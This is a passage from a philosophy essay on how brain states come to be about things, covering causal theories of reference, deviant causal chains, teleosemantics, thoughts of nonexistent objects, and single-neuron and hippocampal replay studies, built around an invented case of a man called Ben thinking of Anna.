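A causal theory of names comes closer to the question about P. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke proposed that a name's reference begins with an act of naming, for example when parents name a baby in its presence. Other people pick up the name from the parents and pass it on. Someone far along this chain can use the name to refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about him. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, repeats Kripke's example of a speaker whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the nuclear bomb. The belief is false, but it is still about Einstein.

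Not every causal chain linking a name to a thing makes the name refer to that thing. Kripke imagined someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The emperor's name is a cause of the aardvark's, but the owner isn't talking about the emperor when he calls his pet. Kripke therefore required each new user of a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from.

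In 1973, the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that even this isn't enough. "Madagascar" was originally a form of the name of part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors told him and applied the name to the island. He presumably meant to use it as they did, and later speakers meant to use it as he did. The chain runs back unbroken to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island. Evans suggested that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Kripke replied that a present intention to refer to a particular thing can override the older intention to keep the reference. Both answers give the right result for Madagascar, but they rely on people already having beliefs or intentions about the island.

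Evans's idea implies that if Clara lives next door for twenty years, and most of what Ben believes about "Anna" comes from watching Clara, his thoughts may eventually be about Clara. That seems possible, and it would explain why he is still wrong about her on the first morning.

The start of the chain also poses a difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". When parents name a baby "Saul", they are in causal contact with the baby, with parts of him, and with the baby as he is at that moment. Someone who points at an animal and introduces the word "tiger" is pointing at a tiger, a feline, a mammal and a vertebrate. Causal contact doesn't settle which of these gets the name. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded that the namer must also have some description in mind, such as "this animal", but they recognised that the words in that description need reference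 too.

In 1984, the American philosopher Penelope Maddy suggested that the namer's brain could determine what was picked out, because contact with gold might stimulate a different group of nerve cells from contact with yellow things in general. Maddy recognized that such cells would be unreliable, since a horse in complete darkness won't stimulate the cells for horses and a distant cow might. She therefore added that the world contains natural kinds, which the cells detect imperfectly. Papic objects that people could then hardly ever name anything except the most natural kind present. Papic also points out that a detector already represents what it detects and can misrepresent it. Maddy's theory therefore does little to explain the content of P, which is itself a pattern in such cells.

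In an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981), an ant crawls across some sand and leaves a track that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. No suitable causal chain connects Churchill to the track. The ant has never seen him and doesn't intend to draw him, so Putnam denies that the track depicts him. Adding a chain doesn't seem to help. Suppose Churchill had walked there that morning, dropping crumbs from a sandwich, and the ant had followed them. Churchill would then be a cause of a track that looks like him, but the track still wouldn't be a picture of him. A cartoonist's drawing would be a picture of Churchill because the cartoonist intends to draw him. As Putnam recognised, that intention must itself be about Churchill, so it needs explaining too.

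### The surgeon who was thinking of Anna

In this constructed case, Anna causes P by an odd route. A surgeon has a chart showing which pattern each electrode site in Ben's brain produces. She knows Anna and passes her in the hospital car park on her way to work. Still thinking of Anna, she picks the site that produces P and switches on the current. Anna is a cause of this occurrence of P, because the surgeon would have picked another site if she hadn't seen Anna. Is this occurrence about Anna?

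It probably is, if Ben finds himself thinking of her. But he would still have thought of her if the surgeon had picked the site at random. The table changes the details one at a time to show how little the car park contributes. Q is a pattern that has never occurred in Ben before and has no connection with anything in his life.

| Whom the surgeon is thinking of | Pattern she produces in Ben | Whom Ben thinks of |
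|---|---|---|
| Anna | P | Anna |
| Nobody | P | Anna |
| Clara | P | Anna |
| Anna | Q | Nobody |

These verdicts assume that P already means Anna in general, so each occurrence of P in Ben means Anna whatever triggers it, including the surgeon. Q has no general meaning when the surgeon produces it, and Anna's presence at the start of the causal chain doesn't give it one.

P has its general meaning as a pattern in Ben, and the same arrangement of firing need not have that meaning elsewhere. If the surgeon produced an identical pattern in a stranger who had never heard of Anna, it would be much like the ant's track.

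A causal theorist can fairly point out that a second, older chain connects Anna with what happens in the operating theatre. Her meetings with Ben shaped his brain so that this site produces this pattern, with its links to his memories of her. That chain would also satisfy Martin and Deutscher's condition, since it runs through a state that the meetings left in Ben. The case is therefore compatible with causes mattering to meaning, but it counts against the idea that any causal chain from Anna is enough.

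Whether Ben makes a mistake is a separate question. He does if the current makes him judge that Anna is standing by the bed and she isn't. If she has followed the surgeon in and is standing there, he is right by luck, but he still doesn't see her, just as the person in Lewis's example doesn't see the scene.

### Three ways to pick out the right route

One proposal is to count a route only if it makes the state reliably sensitive to the object. This excludes the flowerpot, and also the surgeon's choice if she seldom thinks of Anna at work. But suppose the surgeon watches the door for a month and stimulates the site for Q whenever Anna comes in and at no other time. She can tell the sisters apart, so Q tracks Anna better than Ben's own eyes could. By the end of the month, Ben might have learned to treat Q as a sign of Anna. The arrangement was just as reliable on the first morning, but Q meant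 nothing to him then because he had not yet learned to use it that way.

Reliability in this sense adds only facts about what would happen in other circumstances, and those facts have no content. Some versions add more. Keil mentions a proposal about action that appeals to "sufficiently match-ensuring" mechanisms, which make events match the agent's intention. That may be acceptable in a theory of action, which can take the content of an intention for granted, but it would be circular in a theory of content, because we can't tell whether a state matches the world until we know what it represents.

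Millikan's theory of functions suggests a different test. She uses "Normal", with a capital N, for how a mechanism worked on the past occasions when it did what it was selected for, however rare they were, and a Normal explanation describes how it worked then. Our ancestors recognised one another when light or sound from a person reached their senses and matched something left by earlier meetings, never through a surgeon with a chart. So when P occurs in the operating theatre, it isn't a Normal case of recognition, but P keeps its meaning because it keeps its function.

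This seems the right result. The test adds a history of selection to the present chain, and that history has no content. The history also offers an answer to Keil. Physics may not distinguish right routes from wrong ones, but hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for thumping. Selection could likewise distinguish the ways desires usefully moved our ancestors' hands from the fright that loosened the climber's grip.

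The difficulty is how broadly to describe the Normal route. Suppose Ben recognises Anna on a video call, something none of his ancestors could have done. If the Normal route requires light to travel directly from her face to his eyes, the call is deviant. If it requires only some process that depends on her being there, the call counts as Normal, but so does the route through the surgeon who watches the door. Millikan could say that mechanisms for learning have the function of finding new routes, and that some cases will be borderline. This is reasonable, but it makes the test less definite than it first appears.

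Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to keep the reference excludes the aardvark. But it adds an intention about what an earlier speaker referred to, and that intention itself has content. The requirement also doesn't apply to Ben's brain, because Ben has never formed an intention about P. If the surgeon intends P to stand for Anna, her intention gives P only derived content.

### Must the object be a cause at all?

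Some philosophers who explain content by function hold that a state can be about something that isn't among its causes. Neander requires that the state have the function of being produced in response to the thing it means. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, argues that the state need only have the function of covarying with that thing, or occurring more often when it is present. For example, a barometer's needle covaries with storms even though storms don't move it, because a fall in air pressure causes both the needle's movement and the storm.

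Collier's main example is a group of nerve cells in the toad's brain that trigger its attempts to catch prey. They respond best to a rectangular object moving lengthwise, or to a moving square whose sides are at most 43% of the width of the toad's snout. A red earthworm has the right shape, so the cells fire, even though it is distasteful and doesn't count as toad prey. The cells therefore respond to the worm-like shape rather than to the property of being prey, and Neander's theory implies that they represent only that shape. Collier replies that selection favoured cells that fired in the presence of prey often enough to be beneficial overall. On his theory they represent both the shape and the prey. Representing the shape explains how the toad's visual system works, and representing the prey explains why snapping is appropriate.

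Neander argues that such double contents fail to settle what a state means. A toad that snaps at a red earthworm would be right about the shape and wrong about the prey. But that describes the toad fairly well, and also Ben when Clara walks past, since he is right about the face and wrong about the woman. Collier's theory would still have to explain why we mean only the content about the woman when we say that Ben made a mistake.

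The dispute also affects what counts as a wayward chain. Suppose Anna comes home on the 6.10 train, and the noise of the train triggers a state in Ben's brain that makes him put the kettle on. If he learned this because it usually gave him tea with Anna, Collier's approach allows the state to mean that Anna is arriving. She doesn't cause the state, since the train makes the noise and also brings her home. On Neander's approach, the state could mean only the noise or the train. If Collier is right, a state can be about Anna without a causal chain that starts with her, and the state's function matters more than the causal route.

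### The case against causal chains alone

These examples support an argument that causal chains by themselves cannot give a state its meaning:

1. An object can cause a state without the state's being about that object.
2. If causal chains alone gave states their meaning, some feature of the chains, describable without mentioning meaning or function, would separate those that give meaning from those that don't.
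3. There is no such feature.
4. Even a chain of the right kind leads back to several things at once and doesn't select one of them.
5. Therefore, causal chains alone do not give states their meaning.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises together, and the fourth supports it independently.

A defender of causal theories could object to premise 1 that wayward chains prevent seeing, remembering and acting, but not aboutness. Kent's belief is about his accident even though the causal chain runs through Gray. This is true of Kent, but the passer-by hit by the flowerpot has no thought of Anna, and neither does Ben when Q occurs, so the premise seems secure.

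The best reply to the argument is that premise 2 should not exclude functions. Etiological functions depend on what earlier things caused, so appealing to them still means appealing to causes. This reply blocks the conclusion that meaning has no causal explanation, but the argument still works against theories that explain meaning only by the causal chain from an object to a state.

Grice's treatment of seeing suggests a reply to premise 3. The feature may exist even though nobody can describe it yet, just as people could pick out water before they knew any chemistry. This is plausible for seeing, which works by much the same mechanism each time. But Ben can come to think about Anna by meeting her, hearing her voice, reading her letters or listening to gossip, and scientists are much less likely to find one physical process common to all of these.

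A causal theorist can object to premise 4 that only some of a thing's properties make a difference to its effects. When Ben met Anna, her face affected his brain but her job did not. Max Deutsch (2023) uses causal relevance in this way to explain how an act of naming picks out one thing. Papic argues that causal mechanisms still don't single out one referent, although she sees no fundamental reason why a purely causal theory couldn't eventually succeed. In Ben's case, causal relevance excludes Anna's job but favours her face over Anna herself, and Clara has the same face.

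## Thinking of what is absent or does not exist

Every causal account of P relies on the effect that Ben's meetings with Anna had on his brain. But people also think about centaurs, which don't exist and so can't have affected anyone's brain. Either thoughts of centaurs need a separate explanation, or thoughts of Anna also need an explanation other than the causal one.

### Three kinds of absence

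Suppose Anna has moved to Lisbon. Nothing from her reaches Ben as he lies in bed thinking of her, but she exists and he could phone her. Their past meetings explain why P occurs in him.

If Anna has died, her meetings with Ben still took place. Causes often stop existing before their effects do, as when light arrives from a star that has burned out. Philosophers disagree about whether people in the past are as real as people now, but a causal theory doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that Anna existed when she affected Ben. If Ben doesn't know she has died, he may wrongly judge that she is at work, but P is still about her.

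Imaginary things are a harder case. When Ben was five, he invented a friend called Pim, a boy with green hair who lived in the airing cupboard. Ben can still think of Pim, and Z is the neural pattern that occurs when he does. Pim doesn't exist, so he can't have caused Z. Z's causes include a dull afternoon and perhaps a picture book, but Z isn't about either of those.

Some real things are like Pim in this respect. Ben can wonder about the first baby born in 2100, who can't have affected him yet. A causal theory would therefore have to explain how such thoughts are possible even if people never thought about anything imaginary.

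### The argument from non-existent objects

Morgan and Piccinini regard thoughts like Ben's thought of Pim as the central puzzle of aboutness. We can state the puzzle as an argument that aboutness is not a natural relation:

1. Ben's thought of Pim is about Pim.
2. Pim has never existed and never will.
3. A natural relation, such as causation or correlation, holds only between things that exist at some time.
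4. Therefore, no natural relation makes Ben's thought about Pim.
5. Whatever makes a thought about Pim is the same kind of relation as whatever makes a thought about Anna.
6. Therefore, no natural relation makes a thought about Anna.

The argument seems to prove too much. If Ben had an immaterial soul, it couldn't stand next to Pim or hold his hand either, because there is no Pim. Premise 3 is plausible because relations in general, not just physical ones, seem to need both their terms. So the argument gives no support to Brentano's followers, who would face the same puzzle. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong accepted that there are objects that do not exist, and someone who agrees with him could say that thoughts stand in a special relation to them. But both the objects and the relation are mysterious, and most philosophers have looked for another reply.

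Theories that explain content by function, and function by past success, have trouble with representations of things that have never existed. Nearly all sperm fail to perform their function, but they have it because a few succeeded. Morgan and Piccinini imagine nerve cells whose function is to track centaurs. These cells would never have tracked one, so nothing in their past could have given them the function, and theories of this kind assign them no content.

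### Building a thought from parts

Morgan and Piccinini suggest that the brain builds its representation of a centaur from representations of a man's head and torso, a horse's body, and the way the two fit together. Some mechanism has to bind these into a whole. Men and horses exist, so each part can get its content from things the brain has tracked. The whole inherits its content from the parts, although nothing in the world fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same treatment of unicorns, which combines representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them.

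This reply rejects premise 5. The parts of the thought relate to real things, and the whole thought is about a centaur because of how it combines those parts. The reply also covers the first baby born in 2100, since Ben has encountered babies and dates. Morgan and Piccinini call their version a simplistic sketch and do not say which brain systems do the combining. But the basic idea is familiar from language, where people understand new sentences because they know the words and how to put them together.

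It works less well for Pim. Suppose that, by coincidence, a green-haired boy called Pim lived in an airing cupboard in Norwich when Ben was five. He fits every part of Ben's thought, but Ben was not thinking about him. Kripke argued similarly in *Naming and Necessity* that digging up the bones of animals just like the unicorns in the stories would not by itself show that the stories were about those animals. A list of features seems to be the wrong sort of content for a thought about an individual, whether or not the individual exists.

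A defender could answer that Z works like a name. The causal chain behind the name "Anna" begins with a baby, while the chain behind "Pim" begins only with an afternoon's pretending. This explains why the boy in Norwich is irrelevant, since he had no part in the pretending, and how Ben's sister can also think of Pim if she heard about him from Ben. But pretending that there is a boy in the cupboard already involves thoughts about boys and cupboards, so the defender still needs the theory of parts to explain those thoughts.

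Another problem is that a simple representation could represent something that doesn't exist. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, imagines people who represent rocks as heavy in themselves, as if weight had nothing to do with gravity. The same rocks always set off this representation, so it is reliable, but it is always wrong. It would explain why these people expect a rock to be just as hard to lift on the moon. Colours may be a real example, if nothing outside us has the colours we seem to see. Mendelovici argues only that such cases are possible and that a theory of content should not rule them out. "Heavy in itself" might turn out to have parts, but it is harder to see what the parts of red could be. Marc Artiga has defended theories of function against these examples, and Mendelovici has replied to him.

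### Laws without instances

Another reply appeals to laws, which can hold even if nothing meets their conditions. Newton's first law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, though perhaps no body has ever been free of all forces. Likewise, it might be a law that unicorns, if there were any, would cause a certain mental symbol. On Fodor's theory, a horse with a false horn causes the symbol only because a unicorn would cause it, so the symbol means unicorn.

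Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, report an objection by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. If there are no unicorns, it isn't obvious why the symbol's connection to unicorns would be more basic than its connection to horned horses. Saying that someone mistakes a horned horse for a unicorn would assume what the symbol means, as it did with Clara and Anna.

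Pim is a harder case. We can't say what would happen if Ben met Pim without knowing what Pim is like, and the only facts about Pim come from what Ben imagined. The supposed law would depend on the content of Ben's thought, so it can't explain that content.

### Content without an object

The remaining reply is to deny that thoughts of Pim have an object. A thought of the Tooth Fairy, in Robins and De Brigard's example, has a content but no object, like the name "Zeus". On this view, premise 1 is misleading because "Ben's thought is about Pim" describes the thought without reporting a relation between Ben and anybody. Similarly, "Ben is looking for a cheap flat in Mayfair" can be true even if there are none.

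This seems right, and it removes the appearance of a relation with one end missing. It also fits desires. In an example from Morgan and Piccinini, Dizzy wants a martini that will give her eternal life. No such drink exists, but her desire isn't mistaken in the way a belief that it exists would be.

However, the reply shows only that a relation between Ben's thought and Pim can't explain the thought's content. It doesn't explain how the thought gets that content. Combining the reply with the theory of parts is probably the best way to explain thoughts about centaurs and martinis, and perhaps about Pim if we add the history of Ben's pretending. The combination still allows a natural relation to explain why P is about Anna.

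### A footprint and a thought

Anna leaves a footprint in wet sand and goes home. The print is an effect of someone who is now absent, and in Grice's natural sense it means that someone passed. It also preserves some of the foot's shape. But the print isn't thinking of Anna, and few people would say that it is about her in the way Ben's memory of her is.

The case of the passer-by and Anna's flowerpot shows that P needs more than the right cause and a location inside a head to be about an absent object. A doctor might learn something about the accident from the strange pattern in the passer-by's brain, just as a detective could from the footprint or a historian from a diary.

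One candidate is use. In *Why Bother With Mental Representations?*, Buchanan and Grzankowski describe Nico Orlandi's example of a gun's firing pin. The pin is designed to strike when someone pulls the trigger, but it only passes on the effect, and calling it a signal that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. Orlandi suggests that a representation is a stand-in that goes on guiding behaviour when the thing it stands for isn't stimulating the creature. Philosophers often call such a state decoupled, because it can occur and have a use without input from its object.

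Desert ants are a better candidate than guns for representing something absent. An ant that has left its nest keeps track of the distance and direction home. If the wind blows it off course, it walks in systematic loops until it finds the nest. Albert Newen and Gottfried Vosgerau use this example to argue for representations. Buchanan and Grzankowski find it attractive to suppose that the ant has a placeholder for home, which would explain why it starts searching and why it stops. If someone dug up the nest while the ant was away, the ant would presumably search for a place that no longer existed.

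But guiding behaviour is not enough to make a state about something. If Anna once trod on Ben's foot and he has limped ever since, the injury affects how he walks in her absence, but it isn't about her. It seems to matter that the state helps a creature deal with the absent thing. When Ben looks for Anna in a crowded station, for example, P affects where he looks and when he stops.

Even this may not convince someone who doubts that brains contain representations. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) argue that appealing to absent things cannot settle the question, because we first need to know whether simpler abilities, such as dealing with things that are present, require representations. Applied to the ant, their argument suggests that a sceptic could describe the running total and the loops as a mechanism without attributing content to it. The example would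 then be persuasive only to those who already accept that some inner states have content.

The possibility of error may also separate P from a trace. Ben may stop searching when he sees Clara, and the ant may go down the wrong hole. A footprint can mislead a detective, but the mistake is the detective's. However, something can go wrong without representing anything, as when a heart stops. Also, when Ben lies in bed remembering Anna, he makes no mistake, so the possibility of error can't be all that separates this occurrence of P from a trace.

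The last candidate is some sign that P does not concern the present scene. If remembering Anna affected Ben in the same way as seeing her, he would wave to her when he was alone in his bedroom. Marbach, in *Reference to something in activities of presentation*, bases an account of representation on the difference between referring to something in its absence and in its presence, while insisting that the two are closely related.

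Thinking of Anna when she is absent differs from noticing that she is absent. Ben can remember her without thinking about where she is. To notice that she isn't at a party, he needs to know that he would have seen her if she had been there, which is hard to judge in a dark room. Mazor argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that such judgements depend on a simplified model of one's own mind. Telling a memory apart from a perception may require much less than such a model.

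The results for the four examples are as follows:

| | Helps a creature deal with an absent thing | Can be wrong | Has a mark showing that it doesn't concern the present scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's footprint | No | No | No |
| The firing pin | No | It can jam, but not misrepresent | No |
| The ant's record of the way home | Yes | Yes | Not obviously |
| P when Ben remembers Anna | Yes | Yes, as part of a judgement | Usually |

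### Piccinini's account

Piccinini tries to bring these features together in *Nonnatural Mental Representation* (2020). He uses "non-natural" in the broad sense, so the account involves no speakers or audiences. A creature represents something non-naturally if its brain has three things:

1. It has natural representations, which carry information about its actual surroundings.
2. It can run simulations of surroundings that are not actual, using the same resources offline, that is, independently of what its senses are telling it.
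3. It has the function of keeping track of how a simulation departs from its actual surroundings.

His later paper *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) explains the first part in more detail. A brain builds a simulation of its body and surroundings, uses it to guide movement, and updates it with information from the senses and from its own commands to the muscles. The simulation's structure partly corresponds to that of the things it simulates. Signals from those things activate it, but it can also guide behaviour without such signals. As in Dretske's later theory, a state's content depends on the information it has the function of carrying, but for Piccinini that information need only make something more probable, not certain. Piccinini's functions, unlike etiological ones, depend on regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction.

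On this account, when Ben sees Anna, P occurs as part of his simulation of what is in front of him. Later, in bed, his brain activates P again and combines it with a representation of Lisbon. His eyes aren't involved, and he can move the imagined Anna from a café to a tram as he likes. Some internal state or signal indicates that the scene isn't happening in his bedroom. If that signal failed, he might take the scene to be real, as people do in dreams.

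Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, distinguishes representing something that doesn't exist from representing something false. Ben does the former when he thinks of Pim, and the latter when he imagines Anna, who is real, winning a race that she lost. Neither is a mistake, because he does both on purpose. This is the account's main advantage over theories that include only success and error. It also explains why Ben was wrong about Clara but not when he was in bed. When he saw Clara, P was part of his simulation of the actual street.

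The third condition may seem to assume what the account is meant to explain. A simulation departs from Ben's actual surroundings only if it represents them as different from how they are. To keep track of that departure, his brain would apparently need information about what the simulation represents.

The first of two possible answers treats tracking as a label that records whether activity came from the senses or from elsewhere in the brain. A simple switch could produce such a label, so this answer assumes no content. But the condition requires something else, because offline thoughts often match the facts. If Ben shuts his eyes and pictures his bedside lamp exactly as it is, his brain activity will be labelled "offline", although nothing in his simulation departs from his surroundings.

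The other answer is that the brain compares two of its own simulations. In 2023, Piccinini described the system as tracking departures from its "background simulation of the world". Ben's brain can check a daydream against its current model of the world, even though it can't check it against the world directly. That model consists of natural representations, which get their content from information and function. If the theory of natural representation works, the comparison can rely on the model's content without circularity. The signal that marks a departure could then get its content in the same way, from its function of occurring when the two simulations differ.

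This answer seems adequate, but it makes the account depend on the first condition. If natural representation can't explain why P means Anna and not Anna-or-Clara while Ben is looking at her, running P offline won't help. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of Ben's model. If he wrongly believes that Anna is in Lisbon and pictures her on the stairs outside his door, where she is actually standing, his brain will mark the picture as a departure. That is reasonable for an account of what Ben takes to be unreal, but it isn't quite the same as tracking the actual environment.

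In a reply to Piccinini's essay, Mendelovici and Bourget object that he hasn't shown that his conditions are sufficient for ordinary aboutness, which people notice when they see a blue cup or think that 2 + 2 = 4. Piccinini says that whatever explains aboutness is automatically sufficient for it. They agree but say he still has to show that his account explains it.

An invented example illustrates their worry. A computer that controls a flood barrier might keep an up-to-date model of a river, run simulations of storms that never happen, and label each one hypothetical. The computer seems to meet the three conditions, if we grant that its parts have the relevant functions. Some people would conclude that it represents imaginary storms, and others that the conditions leave something out. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that the missing condition may be consciousness, while Piccinini replies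 that people have many unconscious beliefs and desires, which consciousness can't explain.

### Cells that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes put fine electrodes into the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Researchers can use these electrodes to record from single nerve cells while the patients look at pictures or read.

Quiroga, Reddy, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, used this method to record from 993 units in eight patients. The units were in and around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and each was a single cell or a small cluster of cells whose signals the electrode couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to very different pictures of the same person, landmark or object. One responded to various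 photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

The cell that responded to Berry did so for both a drawing and her printed name, which look nothing alike, so no single image could explain its response. This is useful evidence on the distality problem. But the actresses were not in the hospital, so the cells were responding to pictures and words throughout. Each patient saw only about a hundred pictures in a first session, too few to show that a cell responded to only one person. One cell that fired for Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with her in the television series *Friends*. A cell might therefore respond to a person or to things the patient associates with her, just as P may occur when Ben thinks of school.

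Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried (2009) later described a cell that responded to pictures of Luke Skywalker, the hero of the *Star Wars* films, and to his written and spoken name. Skywalker doesn't exist, so if the cell represents whatever it responds to, the best candidates for what it represents are his name and images of the actor Mark Hamill in costume. The patient was presumably thinking of the character, but the recording can't show whether the cell was about Skywalker or Hamill. It does suggest that the brain uses similar cells for real and fictional people.

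### The same cells when nothing is in view

*Internally Generated Reactivation of Single Neurons in Human Hippocampus During Free Recall* (2008) came closer to the case of Ben in bed. Gelbard-Sagiv, Mukamel, Harel and colleagues showed short film clips to 13 patients and recorded from 857 units. After a brief distraction, the patients said which clips came to mind. Some cells that had fired strongly during a particular clip fired strongly again when the patient recalled it. One of these cells had responded to a clip from *The Simpsons*.

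The cells started firing before the patients spoke, so the patients' own words didn't trigger them. This is good evidence that a state can recur without its original stimulus, as a decoupled state must, but weaker evidence about what the state means. Watching the clip and remembering it may both involve the same feeling of amusement, or the same thought of a yellow cartoon family, and a cell that responded to that feeling or thought would have fired both times.

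Wadia, Reed, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Code for Perceiving and Imagining Objects in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, recorded from a part of the brain that helps people recognise objects by sight. About 80% of the visually responsive cells fired more strongly the more an object had of a certain combination of visual features. About 40% of the cells that did so responded much the same way when patients imagined particular objects as when they saw them.

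These cells respond to features that many objects share, so a group of them can represent an object that none of them represents alone. That fits the idea that thoughts have parts, though the patients imagined real objects, not nonexistent ones such as centaurs. Many cells also did not respond the same way during imagining as during seeing. That difference might mark an image as imagined, or it might only reflect that imagining is usually fainter than seeing.

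In *Pronouns Reactivate Conceptual Representations in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self, Possel and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus while patients read. They found cells that responded to a particular noun and fired again when the patient reached a pronoun that referred to it. If a patient read "Anna and Tom went into a bar" and then "She sat down", a cell that responded to "Anna" might fire again at "she".

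In another story, "she" would refer to someone other than Anna. The cell's response therefore depends on what the patient has understood so far, and a correlation with the printed word can't explain it. Of these studies, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that such cells merely react to stimuli. But a patient has to understand the sentence to work out who "she" is, so the cell's response may result from that understanding. In that case, the response doesn't explain how the patient came to think about Anna.

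### Replay in rats

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at particular locations. When it runs along a track, the cells for successive places fire one after another, and researchers can tell from them roughly where the rat is. Foster and Wilson (2006), in *Reverse Replay of Behavioural Sequences in Hippocampal Place Cells During the Awake State*, recorded from rats that had stopped at the end of a track. The place cells for the stretch the rats had just run fired again, much faster and in reverse order.

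Replay does more than copy past experience. *Hippocampal Replay Is Not a Simple Function of Experience* (Gupta, van der Meer, Touretzky and Redish, 2010) reports sequences corresponding to routes that were open to the rats but that they had never taken. These routes joined places the rats had visited, much as a centaur joins a man to a horse. A footprint cannot correspond in this way to a walk that nobody took.

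Some evidence also suggests that rats use the activity that accompanies replay. Replay often occurs during ripples, which are short bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus. Jadhav, Kemere, German and Frank (2012) interrupted ripples with brief electrical pulses while rats were learning their way around a W-shaped track. The rats became worse at choices that depended on remembering where they had just been. Since the pulses interrupted everything that happens during a ripple, the result doesn't prove that the order in which the cells fired mattered.

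Place cells fit Piccinini's account better than anything in the human recordings does. Morgan and Piccinini describe an influential model in which place cells form a network, and a bump of activity moves across it as the animal moves. The model's proposers thought it misleading to call any single cell a representation, because the network is what works like a map. On this model, replay would be the map running offline. A ripple might even serve as a sign that the map is offline, though nobody has shown that ripples have the function of marking anything. They wouldn't mark a route as imaginary, because they also accompany replay of routes the rat has taken.

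The recordings do not show whether replay is about a route. Robins and De Brigard point out that neuroscientists who say a cell represents something often mean only that it is causally or statistically connected with a stimulus, usually one that exists. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, takes the place-cell findings to show that these states have no aboutness. Others, including Eric Thomson and Piccinini, think that neuroscientists can observe representations and manipulate them in experiments. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, argues that these appeals to experiment do not settle whether representations exist. An electrode can record that the cells for an untried route fired in order, but deciding whether the rat was representing that route requires a theory of what representing is.

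## Does meaning need interpreters?

Neuroscientists who read a rat's position from its place cells need a chart that pairs cells with places. Ben's neuroscientist has a similar chart, with "Anna" written beside P. Some philosophers think that all meaning depends on interpreters, so a pattern in a brain is about something only if somebody, or something, interprets it. If they are right, theorists who trace P's meaning to causes and functions are mistaken.

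### Three ways of depending on other people

It is easy to confuse three claims about how thought depends on others:

- People can acquire some thoughts only from others. Ben could not have come to think about mortgages if nobody had ever told him about them.
- Other people partly fix what some thoughts are about. In an example of Putnam's, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because he relies on people who can.
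- Nothing has content unless there are interpreters.

The claim about acquisition does not support the others. Ben could not have learned to swim without his father, but whether he is swimming now does not depend on his father. The elm example doesn't show that all content needs interpreters either, since the experts may have had thoughts about elms before anyone relied on their expertise. Only the claim about interpreters conflicts with the idea that P is about Anna in its own right.

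### Symbols, conventions and nerve cells

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that P could be a symbol. Their argument, from *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbol means something only because there is a convention for using it correctly.
2. Only creatures that can follow rules, break them and correct one another have conventions.
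3. Nerve cells can do none of this, and Ben does not use P according to a rule, because he has never heard of it.
4. Therefore, P is not a symbol.
5. Anything that is not a symbol can have only natural meaning.
6. Therefore, if P "represents" Anna, it does so only as tree rings represent a tree's age.

The argument is plausible as far as step 4, but premise 5 is much harder to defend. Grice thought that some gestures have non-natural meaning without being conventional. An answer on AskPhilosophers contrasts smoke with the word "occupied" on a door and asks whether convention is the only source of non-natural meaning. If it were, the answer says, thoughts would be a problem. One problem would be that people can hardly agree on a convention unless they already have thoughts about what they are agreeing on.

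Functions offer a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Bennett and Hacker could fairly reply that a heart can fail without misrepresenting anything. But this shows only that functional theorists have to specify which functions give rise to content. The argument from convention doesn't show that they can't.

Bennett and Hacker (2024), in *The Representational Fallacy in Neuroscience and Psychology*, point out that a portrait's paint or marble is distinct from what the portrait depicts, whereas a mental image seems to have content but no medium. This may be a good reason not to treat Ben's image of Anna as a picture in his mind, but it doesn't count against P, whose medium is nerve cells.

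They also object to saying that brains, rather than people, perceive and remember. Schaal's (2005) review of their 2003 book, *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, reports their conclusion that neuroscientists' theories are largely dualistic, even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain. Roughly, in these theories the brain has replaced the soul as the thing inside a person that thinks. It is certainly Ben, not P, who mistakes Clara for Anna. But something about Ben must make his judgement a judgement about Anna, and P could be part of it.

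### What researchers call a representation

Bennett and Hacker's conclusion is partly about the word "representation", and a survey can investigate how scientists use it. Favela and Machery (2023) conducted one for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. Favela put the number of responses at about 800 in a discussion with Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* According to the published paper, 736 people completed the survey, and after exclusions the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

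Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures of things such as faces. They then rated six descriptions of this response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two were causal, describing the brain as responding to the stimulus or processing it. A third described it as carrying information about the stimulus. The other three implied that the brain's activity was about the stimulus, for example by describing the activity as representing it.

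Neuroscientists and psychologists generally accepted the causal and informational descriptions. When asked whether the activity represented the stimulus, they chose "neither agree nor disagree" on average, and their answers clustered there instead of splitting into two camps. Yet a very large majority also said that cognition involves representations. Changing the details of the experiment made little difference to their use of the word:

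| Detail that varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single cell responded, or a whole brain area | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses too | Psychologists were more willing if it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The description showed the area's place in a wider network, or didn't | No clear effect |

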